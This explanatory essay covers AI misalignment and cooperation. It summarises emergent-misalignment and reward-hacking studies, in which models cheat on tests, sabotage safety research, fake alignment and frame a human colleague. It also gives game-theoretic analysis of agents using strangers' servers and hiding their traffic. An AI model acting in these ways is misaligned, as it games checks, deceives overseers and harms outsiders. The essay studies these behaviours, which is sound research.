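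Both sides treated a machine's goal as an objective that its designers write down. LeCun accepted that designers cannot predict everything a machine will do to pursue its objective. He and Russell disagreed about whether people would notice a bad objective in time. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks and kept changing its objectives as side effects appeared. Russell thought this proved his point, because a platform connecting billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human survival.

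Pinker also argued against stories in which a machine takes its instructions too literally, such as an AI system that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called these stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine that can outwit everyone but can't work out what people meant. His point about the machine is hard to reconcile with his own view of motivation. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, an AI system could know that nobody wanted the town flooded and still have no goal that gave it a reason to hold the water back. His point about the engineers is better, but it depends on how thoroughly they test the machine and whether their tests resemble the conditions in which it will work.

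### Four relations between intention and harm

LeCun claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". To judge whether something similar is true of smaller harms, we need to distinguish several ways harm can relate to what people intended.

Someone may intend the harm. For example, a principal could tell an agent to break into a competitor's server and ruin its backups. Bengio worried that someone like this might release a dangerous AI system out of greed for power, even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

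A company may also foresee harm and accept it. Its managers might learn from logs that its agent sometimes uses strangers' machines, and decide that an occasional fine costs less than a repair. Russell's example was the fossil-fuel industry. By his account, the companies anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. He offered them as a counterexample to LeCun's claim because they were not founded to warm the planet.

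In other cases the harm comes from an omission in the objective. The coffee robot harms the person because its reward covers only coffee. An agent might break into the server for the same reason if its developers reward it for finishing simulations cheaply and never thought about other people's computers. Russell equated the damage from such omissions with externalities. He suggested designing AI systems to be uncertain about what people value, so that they would leave alone anything whose value they were unsure of.

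Finally, training may produce a goal that nobody wrote down. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a language model until its output scores well, without writing a formula for how it should treat strangers' property. The resulting model may have tendencies they never considered. LeCun's remedy of adding a missing term is harder to apply here, because developers cannot read the model's goals to see what is missing.

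Cooperation can arise by accident too, if a model picks up respect for property from human writing.

### Where "by default" begins

We can easily find the coffee robot's default behaviour by deleting the safeguard from its objective and seeing what it does. A language model has no single default that we can find this way. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make it better at completing tasks. A model without training in good conduct could be the model as it was after pretraining, which continues text but doesn't yet work on tasks for anyone, or a model that has also had all the training for task success. These two models might treat the server's owner quite differently, and both depend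 on deliberate choices about which text to include and which tasks to reward.

Pretraining is not neutral either, because human writing contains norms of cooperation along with countless examples of people breaking them. In a small test reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer to less than 1 per cent of multiple-choice questions when its instructions described it as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. When the instructions asked it to indicate what a misaligned AI model would choose, it did so for 99 per cent. The model was only following instructions, so this is not evidence of a hidden wish to misbehave, but it shows that the model can reproduce both patterns well. The paper's main claim is that discussion of AI can be self-fulfilling, because what people write about AI systems affects how well aligned those systems turn out to be. If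 that is right, stories about treacherous machines help shape how AI systems behave by default.

Further training shifts this mixture, sometimes even when the material is harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that training a model to write secure code can also weaken its good behaviour somewhat. To measure the effect of insecure code, they therefore compare a model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, rather than with the original model. This baseline is a choice, as is the baseline for an imposed cost. It lets experiments test how a model's conduct changes when developers alter one part of its training and keep the rest the same, instead of asking what the model would do by default.

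### When training on one fault produces others

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues that started this line of research. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on programming requests paired with insecure code. The answers never mentioned the security flaws. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. About 20 per cent of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, and the figure rose to 65 per cent when the questions resembled programming tasks.

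Two comparisons suggest why this happened. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that flawed code implies malice when the assistant adds the flaws without telling the user, but not when the user has asked for them.

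The figure of 20 per cent exaggerates how common the behaviour was. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it comes from eight questions the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

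They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 openly available models, both very large, showed it in both training runs. They also found models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40 but was not yet measurably more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced the effect, the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early and still keep at least 90 per cent of the skill.

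Other training data produces the effect more readily. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 27 to 35 per cent on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Evidence that a model is misaligned therefore doesn't necessarily show that it would violate the non-imposition principle. For example, we can't tell from a chatbot's praise of Nazis whether it would use somebody's server without paying.

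### Models that learned to cheat

A November 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to ordinary AI development. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in their instructions or through specially written documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a signal of success before any test had run. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the work. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the training had not rewarded them for doing so.

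*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent even though the models still cheated. Safety training that used only chat-like conversations removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

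In March 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models usually learned to cheat, but only some became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting had no clear benefit. In one test that bears on imposed costs, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can invent a violation and blame a colleague. After learning to cheat, one small model failed this test in 65 per cent of trials, although it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of one set of ordinary questions and 5.5 per cent of another. In a second run with a different random starting point, it failed in 39 per cent. Learning to cheat may not explain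 all of the misalignment, since a version of the model that could not cheat in training also became slightly more misaligned.

Later in 2026, Jose and Stastny reported a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. The model became more misaligned as it learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting prevented this. Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

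Jose and Stastny's explanation is that human writing already links cheating to other kinds of bad behaviour, and that their documents were too few to break the link. In a further experiment they created a new link. A model read documents in which cheating models judged ethical questions by their consequences, and when it later learned to cheat, it began to judge them that way too. If the explanation is correct, language models learn from human text both the rules and what sort of character breaks each one, and a model that breaks a rule may take on the rest of that character. Knowing that cheating is wrong would then make a cheating model behave worse in other ways. The researchers tested only one model, and they do not claim that their documents were as powerful as the far larger training that AI companies can run.

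These experiments count against the idea that someone must design harmful behaviour explicitly. The researchers chose flawed data or tasks that encouraged cheating, but they did not set out to teach models to blame colleagues or threaten people. LeCun's comparison with brakes is better supported, because developers found several simple changes that reduce the effect. However, it is hard to know whether the changes have worked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when it was told to answer in the form of program code. Inoculation prompting can leave a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models that were told they were malicious while training on insecure code behaved better on the usual tests, but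 some misbehaviour came back when they were told merely that they were truthful.

The researchers knew which cues to try because they knew what the flawed data looked like. A developer who doesn't know that the data is flawed wouldn't know which cues to try. An agent could then behave well in every conversation its developers test but badly at a command line, where it would come across the stranger's server.

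### Selection by competition

Competition between companies could favour AI systems that impose costs on others even if no company wants them to. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes this argument by analogy with natural selection. He imagines one company giving its agent the rule "don't break the law" and another giving its agent the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and can occasionally make more profit by breaking the law. Other companies copy the looser rule, and those that refuse lose business. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI system to spread at the expense of others, whatever the system or its makers intend.

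The server example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1 agent in 100 breaks into servers, and the other 99 pay 7 to rent them. An intruder has a one in ten chance of incurring a penalty of 10, so breaking in earns the principal 9 on average, while renting earns 3. If companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of intruders to renters triples every round. Intruders make up 45 per cent of agents after four rounds and 71 per cent after five. The owner's loss of 6 does not affect this result, because the owner has no influence over which agents companies copy. But if the penalty rises to 80, breaking in earns only 2 on average, and the ratio falls by a third each round.

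This kind of selection needs variation among AI systems, a link between their traits and success, and a way for successful traits to persist. Variation is easy to find. Companies write different instructions for their agents, and two runs of the same training produced very different rates in the test with the framed colleague.

Persistence is less certain. Companies can copy a model perfectly, and misalignment can also pass from one model to another when developers train the second on the first one's output, as Schreiber and Goldstein note. But while animals pass traits to their offspring without anyone checking them first, companies often replace their models, and a developer that discovers an unwanted trait can try to train it away.

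Whether selfish conduct helps an AI system succeed depends on who bears the cost. The market should punish a model that cheats on tests, because its customer gets broken software, but it may reward one that gives its customer a cheap simulation by quietly using a stranger's server. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers some conduct that a workable non-imposition principle would allow. He says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, but most people permit losses from fair competition. He could therefore be right about which AI systems will spread without having shown that they would all violate the principle.

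Pinker, writing before Hendrycks, gives critics their best reply, which is that people decide what survives. Engineers develop technology in small steps, testing and adjusting it to meet many requirements at once, including safety. He notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, although companies competed throughout. Animal breeding supports him too. Competing farmers have bred cattle to be docile because docile cattle suit them. Competition among developers could favour considerate agents in the same way, provided customers and regulators can recognise them.

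Hendrycks expects this control to weaken, because companies that stop checking their agents' work save time and money, and their competitors then have to do the same. Pinker's accident figures also cover harm that is unusually easy to count. Governments could regulate factories and cars because they had statistics on deaths. If an agent slightly raises an owner's electricity bill and the owner never learns why, the harm does not appear in any statistics, so nobody would know to select against that agent.

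## When does self-interest alone lead agents to cooperate?

Competing agents also deal with one another, and an agent that cheats a partner today may lose that partner's help tomorrow. Game theorists have shown that this threat can be enough to make a purely selfish agent cooperate, depending mainly on how much the agent cares about the future and how reliably its partners notice cheating.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

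Suppose two agents do jobs for each other. Each can do its job properly (cooperate) or deliver junk (defect). The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two selfish agents meet only once, both defect. Defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Each agent therefore earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

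Now suppose they meet every day, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round later is worth now. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

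3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 cooperates because cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. With a discount factor of 0.4, it defects because cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth about 5.7.

The discount factor can also include the chance that the dealings end. An agent that values later payoffs as much as present ones, but thinks each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, has a discount factor of 0.9. A known ending is worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. If both agents know that they will meet exactly ten times, neither can retaliate after round ten, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.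 This reasoning requires each agent to know that the other knows the length of the game, and so on for about as many levels as there are rounds, so it may break down in practice. But a language-model agent working to a deadline often knows when its dealings will end.

### Agents that are hard to catch

Permanent retaliation is a weaker threat if partners can miss a defection. Suppose a partner notices each defection only with probability *d*, and otherwise carries on cooperating. One defection gains the agent 2 now. If the partner notices, the agent earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss worth 2γ/(1 − γ) today. Cooperation pays when *d* × 2γ/(1 − γ) is at least 2, which simplifies to

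γ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

If the partner always notices, the threshold is 0.5 as before. It rises to 0.8 if the partner notices a quarter of defections, and to 0.99 if it notices one in a hundred.

The weather-simulation agent faces a similar choice if it needs the stranger's server every night. Renting earns its principal 3 a night and breaking in earns 10. Suppose the owner notices a break-in with probability *d*, and then secures the server and never rents to the agent again. The agent weighs 7 extra tonight against the risk of losing 3 on every later night, so it rents only if γ is at least 7/(7 + 3*d*). That is 0.7 if the owner always notices and about 0.96 if the owner notices one break-in in ten. If an agent is hard to observe, self-interest therefore stops it from breaking in only if it is very patient.

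An agent that can return under a new identity loses nothing from permanent retaliation, however often its partners catch it cheating. Its partners can protect themselves by giving every newcomer poor terms at first, but this also penalizes honest newcomers.

Deletion also weakens the threat. If an agent values only what happens while it exists, and its operator has a 20 per cent chance of deleting it each round, a discount factor of 0.95 falls to 0.76. That is high enough to sustain cooperation if partners always notice defection, but too low if they notice it only a quarter of the time. An agent that cares about its principal's simulations rather than its own survival may behave differently, because a ruined relationship with server owners would also hurt its successor.

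Copying an AI agent can make cooperation easier or harder. If a thousand copies trade under one name and partners hold all of them responsible, one copy that cheats puts the business of the other 999 at risk. If each copy has its own name, a principal can send a disposable copy to cheat and keep the rest for honest trade.

### What repetition permits

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Permanent retaliation by both players is an equilibrium once γ reaches 0.5. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium, because if the partner will defect whatever happens, cooperating lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0.

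The folk theorem describes how many other equilibria there are. It applies to games that are repeated without a known end and whose players are patient enough. Any average payoffs the game can produce can then be sustained by some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In this game, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation at 3 each, but also an equilibrium in which both average only 1.1.

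The theorem also allows for exploitation. Suppose both agents cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first defects and the second still cooperates. The first averages 4 a round and the second 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second agent does better by accepting the pattern than by refusing and getting 1 a round. The theorem therefore permits cooperation but doesn't predict it, because which equilibrium agents reach depends on things outside the theorem, such as custom, communication and what each expects of the other.

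The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this around 1980 by inviting researchers to submit computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, with the payoffs in the table above. In the first tournament, 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, a program by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged about 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. Tit for tat also won a second tournament, which had 62 entries from people who knew the results of the first.

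Tit for tat won by reaching mutual cooperation with many different programs. It never defects first, so it cannot outscore its partner in any single match. It punishes a defection at once but cooperates again as soon as its partner does, and its partners can easily work out what it is doing.

Because tit for tat is mild, it deters defection only if agents give more weight to future payoffs. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while steady cooperation earns 3 every round. Deterring this alternation requires 3 + 3γ to be at least 5, so γ must be at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. Mistakes also reduce what tit-for-tat players earn. If one of two such players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 a round until another mistake interrupts the cycle.

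The tournaments are good evidence that simple reciprocity can succeed without central enforcement, but the conditions favored it. Every program saw accurately what its partner had done in each round, and none could return under a new name. The result also depended on which programs entered. Among programs that always defect, a lone tit-for-tat program would lose the first round of each match and never meet a partner that cooperated.

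### Reputation

Partners can make up for poor observation by sharing what they learn. Suppose an agent deals with four partners every round, each notices being cheated a quarter of the time, and all four retaliate forever if any of them notices. If the agent cheats all four at once, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. The threshold for cooperation falls from 0.8 to about 0.59. Cheating only one partner would be even less worthwhile, because the agent would gain less and could lose just as much.

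Online markets already rely on reputation. Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro's company, recommended removing anonymity to make people more accountable, and gave the ratings on eBay and Amazon as examples. But customers can rate only what they know about, and they may never learn whose server the agent used. The server owner's complaint affects the agent's reputation only if it reaches someone the agent wants to deal with and that person cares.

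### Artificial players in a public goods game

Reciprocity is harder in large groups, because someone who stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else. Economists study this with the public goods game. Each player either puts 1 into a pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor *r*, and the players share it equally, including those who put in nothing. In a group of five with *r* = 3, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the contributor. Everyone does better if all contribute than if none do, but a selfish player contributes only if *r* is at least 5.

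Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated replacing some of the players with AI agents. Their model had 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher scores left more descendants. They compared three rules for the AI agents.

Under the first rule, the agents always contributed. This raised total cooperation, but the players themselves were no more willing to contribute, because a player gained just as much as before by keeping its money.

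In the second case, each player controlled the agents around it. Players set these agents to contribute, which cost the players nothing because the agents paid. The players still kept their own money at the same values of *r* as before. Hintze and Adami compare this with a driver who programs other cars to give way to him.

Under the third, the agents copied the player, and this did change the players' behaviour. Let ρ be the share of a player's *k* neighbours that are copying agents. A player who contributes brings in ρ*k* further contributions, so its own 1 returns *r*(1 + ρ*k*)/(*k* + 1). Contributing therefore pays when

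*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(ρ*k* + 1).

With four neighbours, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if one of them is a copying agent, and to about 1.7 if two are. If all four are, it falls to 1, so an agent gains by contributing whenever the pot grows at all.

The study, later published in *npj Complexity*, involved no people or language models, although a Michigan State University news release, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), described AI agents that "override natural human greed". Hintze and Adami assumed that agents can observe and copy players without error. If half the neighbours are agents but only half of those manage to copy the player, the threshold rises from 1.7 to 2.5.

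Only the players in this study act from self-interest. The modellers designed the copying agents to reciprocate, and the selfish players then found that cooperating benefited them. The study therefore supports designing AI agents to reciprocate, but it is not evidence that they would do so by default.

### Coopetition

Omohundro, who described a chess robot that would rob banks, also looked for reasons why AI systems might live in peace. In slides for a talk on "coopetition", Omohundro (2009) described economic life as cooperating to create value while competing over how to divide it. Computer makers, for instance, all gain when more people buy PCs, but they compete for shares of the profit. A predator and a gazelle compete over the gazelle's meat, but both gain by avoiding useless chases.

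He distinguished cooperation that benefits both sides, cooperation that avoids a loss for both, and compassion, where at least one side cares about the other. Only compassion requires more than self-interest. Gains can come from working at a larger scale, or from differences in what the parties can do or want. For example, cleaner fish want food and hammerhead sharks want clean skin, so both benefit when the fish eat what is on the sharks' skin.

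Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, considered AI systems that can redesign their own physical form. A system on its own would become compact and energy-efficient. If several were in conflict, each would make itself so complicated that its rivals would have to waste resources on observing and predicting it. This waste, which Omohundro called "Mutually Assured Distraction", would give them all a reason to negotiate. He suggested that they could keep the peace through limited surveillance, a constitution or changes to their own goals. He also thought that weaker systems might survive beside stronger ones, because posing a hard problem takes less computation than solving it.

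This gives AI systems a motive for peace, but the motive alone is not enough reason to expect it. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma also have a motive to reach mutual cooperation, and that isn't enough to make them cooperate. Similarly, in Omohundro's own history of life, cells joined into bodies and people into societies, but bodies need immune systems to control cancer, and societies need police and courts to control crime.

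### Why capable agents might still fight

A fight between rational agents is puzzling because it wastes something they could have shared. Suppose two agents dispute computing power worth 10, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would use up 2 by fighting. Each expects a net gain of 3 from a fight, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 3.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asked why highly capable AI systems might fail to agree on such a split. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human capabilities. Clifton wrote the piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale, and built on a 1995 analysis of war by the political scientist James Fearon.

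One cause of avoidable fights is private information that an agent has reason to hide. Suppose agents A and B are in a dispute over something worth 10, and A doesn't know whether B is strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. After subtracting the losses from fighting, a strong B expects 6 from a fight and a weak B expects nothing. If A offers slightly more than 6, B always accepts and A keeps just under 4. If A makes only a token offer, a weak B accepts and A keeps nearly 10, while a strong B fights and A expects nothing. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong, the token offer gives A nearly 7 on average, so A takes the risk. Three times in ten this leads to a fight, even though both sides would have preferred a split of 3 for A and 7 for B. A strong B could prevent the fight by proving its strength, but just claiming to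 be strong wouldn't help, because a weak B would claim the same. The proof might also expose a weakness that A could exploit later.

Agents may also be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement. Suppose A would probably win today, but B is growing and will be stronger next year. B could offer A a generous deal today and break it next year, so A may attack now even though both would prefer a deal that B had to keep.

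The ability to make firm commitments can also lead agents to fight, if their commitments clash. Each agent might bind itself in advance to accept no less than 6 of the 10. If each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will give way, and expects 3 from a fight otherwise, committing is worth 5.4 on average, more than the 5 from an even split. But if both commit, they fight and expect only 3 each.

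Finally, an agent may have a taste for conflict. Clifton's examples include spite, love of risk and refusal to forgive. If a spiteful agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma subtracts half its partner's payoff from its own, the discount factor it needs for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. If it subtracts the whole payoff, it cares only about being ahead. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0 to it, so it loses nothing from retaliation, and no discount factor below 1 will make it cooperate. Clifton warns that AI training could produce spite if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, because harming an opponent then counts as success.

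Advanced AI systems might overcome some of these problems better than people do. They could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty, or let rivals inspect copies of them, though the rivals would need to know that the copies were genuine. Clifton adds that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do any of this, or might fear falling behind while they make themselves easier to inspect. Some systems may also be too complex for others to verify. Even a partial improvement could do harm, because an agent whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

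*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same kind of analysis to conflict between AI systems and people, and argues that problems of information and commitment are especially likely there. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and changes in relative power could make bargains hard to trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AI systems that try to do what their overseers want could still end up in conflicts that no overseer would endorse, because they might lack the skills to cooperate or misunderstand what their overseers would accept in a bargain.

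### Bargains at an outsider's expense

Suppose all these problems are solved and two agents cooperate perfectly. They share the work on a large simulation, and its traffic clogs a neighbour's internet connection. If both do their share, each earns 3 and the neighbour loses 4. If either shirks, the simulation stays small and she loses nothing. She cannot retaliate because she doesn't know where the traffic comes from and has nothing the agents want.

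The condition for cooperation doesn't include her loss. The agents need a discount factor of 0.5 to keep their bargain, whether she loses 4 a round or 400. If she loses 4, mutual cooperation produces a total of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, the same as mutual defection, so cooperating only moves 4 units from her to the agents.

Anything that helps the agents trust each other harms her. If both have a discount factor of 0.6 and notice only a quarter of each other's defections, their bargain collapses and her connection works. If they install better monitoring and notice every defection, they cooperate indefinitely and she is worse off in every round. Reputation systems on illegal online markets have the same effect because they let criminals trust one another. Bidders at an auction can collude against the seller, and some economists worry that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without an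 explicit agreement.

Several of the examples of cooperation above have such a victim. One of Omohundro's examples is airlines whose frequent-flier programmes tie customers to them, which lets competing airlines all raise their prices. The customers agreed to buy their tickets but had no part in the arrangement that made the tickets more expensive. Hintze and Adami imagine a company whose self-driving cars are especially considerate to other cars of the same brand. Its customers would get through traffic faster, perhaps because everyone else waited longer.

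The skills that make agents good at cooperating can also make them good at coercion. An agent that understands what a partner needs can propose a better bargain, but it can also find out where the partner is vulnerable. An agent that can make credible promises can probably make credible threats too. Designers cannot simply remove the ability to coerce, because cooperation often relies on it. For example, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep agents cooperating, and a legal contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it.

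Researchers in cooperative AI have nevertheless suggested that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill would probably benefit society overall. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while the harm to others is a side effect. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both take lessons remain evenly matched. Larger and more inclusive groups also seem to have fared better historically than small parasitic ones. The argument depends heavily on the improvements being widely shared. If the neighbour has no agent of her own to trace the traffic and negotiate for her, she has nothing to offset the other agents' greater skill.

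A court could give her the power to retaliate. Suppose it can trace the traffic to the agents in one round out of four. If it made them split the repayment of her loss of 4 each time it caught them, each would pay 0.5 a round on average, far less than the 2 that each gains by cooperating. Lester's rule, which multiplies restitution to reflect the chance of escaping, would make them pay 16 when caught, or 8 each. That averages 2 a round for each agent, which cancels the gain and leaves them no reason to prefer the bargain to mutual defection. If they then learned to disguise their traffic so that the court traced it only one time in eight, the same payment would remove only half their gain, and selfish agents would return to the bargain.

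## Would rational agents adopt non-imposition as a principle rather than a tactic?

The agents that share a simulation at their neighbour's expense treat restraint as a tactic, because they hold back only when the court is likely to catch them. If they held non-imposition as a principle, they would keep the neighbour's connection clear even when nobody could trace the traffic. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest gives rational agents a reason to adopt moral principles and keep to them. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the fullest attempt of this kind. The political theorist Margaret Moore describes its central aim as deriving morality from non-moral premises about rational choice.

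Gauthier had once thought this impossible, writing in 1967 that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave while finishing the book, Gauthier (1983) took this back and argued that egoism defeats itself. The egoist in the lecture maximises something that has no necessary link with what other people value, as Omohundro's chess robot does, so he need not be greedy.

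One game in the lecture shows a problem for egoists who interact. Three players each show heads or tails without talking to one another. If all show heads, each wins $1, and none could do better by switching alone. But if C is going to show heads, A and B would win $1.50 each by both showing tails, because they would take C's dollar. C can foresee this and show tails too, which saves the dollar. A and B can foresee that and return to heads, and then C should return to heads as well, which starts the cycle again. Gauthier concluded that no egoistic rule can give consistent advice in every situation. In the simpler and more familiar Prisoner's Dilemma, the egoists' rule gives clear advice, but two egoists who follow it earn less than two agents who keep their bargains.

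### Free-riders, parasites and the proviso

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* broadly defines a free-rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards its cost. Gauthier distinguished free-riders from parasites, who shift the cost to someone else. The non-imposition principle is mainly a rule against parasites. An agent that uses forecasts from a volunteer-run weather archive and never donates is a free-rider, but the volunteers are no worse off than if the agent didn't exist. An agent that runs its simulation on a stranger's server without paying is a parasite, because the owner bears the cost of 6.

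Gauthier's own rule against them is a proviso adapted from John Locke's limit on what people may take from nature. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that it forbids worsening other people's situation unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. It does not require anyone to improve another person's situation. Gauthier judges whether someone is worse off by comparing their situation with what they could have expected in the agent's absence. Without the agent, the owner would have an idle server and a smaller electricity bill, so the break-in worsens the owner's position.

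Gauthier applied the same test to the exception for protecting one's own position, asking how well off one would be without the other person. The principal's gain of 10 comes from the owner's machine, so the agent can't claim that it needs to break in to avoid being worse off than it would be without the owner. But the two agents whose traffic clogs the neighbour's connection would earn 3 each whether or not she existed, so stopping for her sake would leave them worse off than in a world without her. On this reading the proviso lets them carry on, although they are parasites. The non-imposition principle requires them to stop, because it compares her position with what it would have been had they done nothing.

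In the theory, the proviso mainly sets the starting point for bargaining. Each party then claims a share of the gains from cooperating. Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would minimize the largest concession, measuring each concession as a proportion of what that party could have claimed. Since a night on the server is worth 10 to the principal and costs the owner 6, they have 4 to divide. Each could claim all 4, so each gives up half and the price is 8.

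Now suppose the agent can threaten to break in, which would take 1 in effort and risk from its principal's gain. Without a deal, the principal gets 9 and the owner loses 6. A deal saves only the 1 spent on breaking in. If they split that equally, the price is 0.5 and the owner agrees to lose 5.5 a night. Both sides would consent to this, so an agreement protects people only if something like the proviso already rules out the threat.

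### Constrained maximisers

Once the owner has handed over the password, the agent could break the agreement by using the server without paying. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) sets out Gauthier's distinction between two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when no other action would benefit it more at that moment. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement if it expects to do better by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated, even if cheating would benefit it more. If it expects the other party to cheat, it defects too.

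In repeated dealings, fear of retaliation can make straightforward and constrained maximisers behave alike until the last round. In that round, a straightforward maximiser will cheat, while a constrained maximiser will still cooperate if it expects its partner to cooperate too.

An agent might benefit from being constrained. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if its partner exploits it. Suppose also, for now, that everyone can see what kind of agent everyone else is. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, so it always gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 when it meets another constrained maximiser and 1/3 otherwise, so it always does at least as well as a straightforward one.

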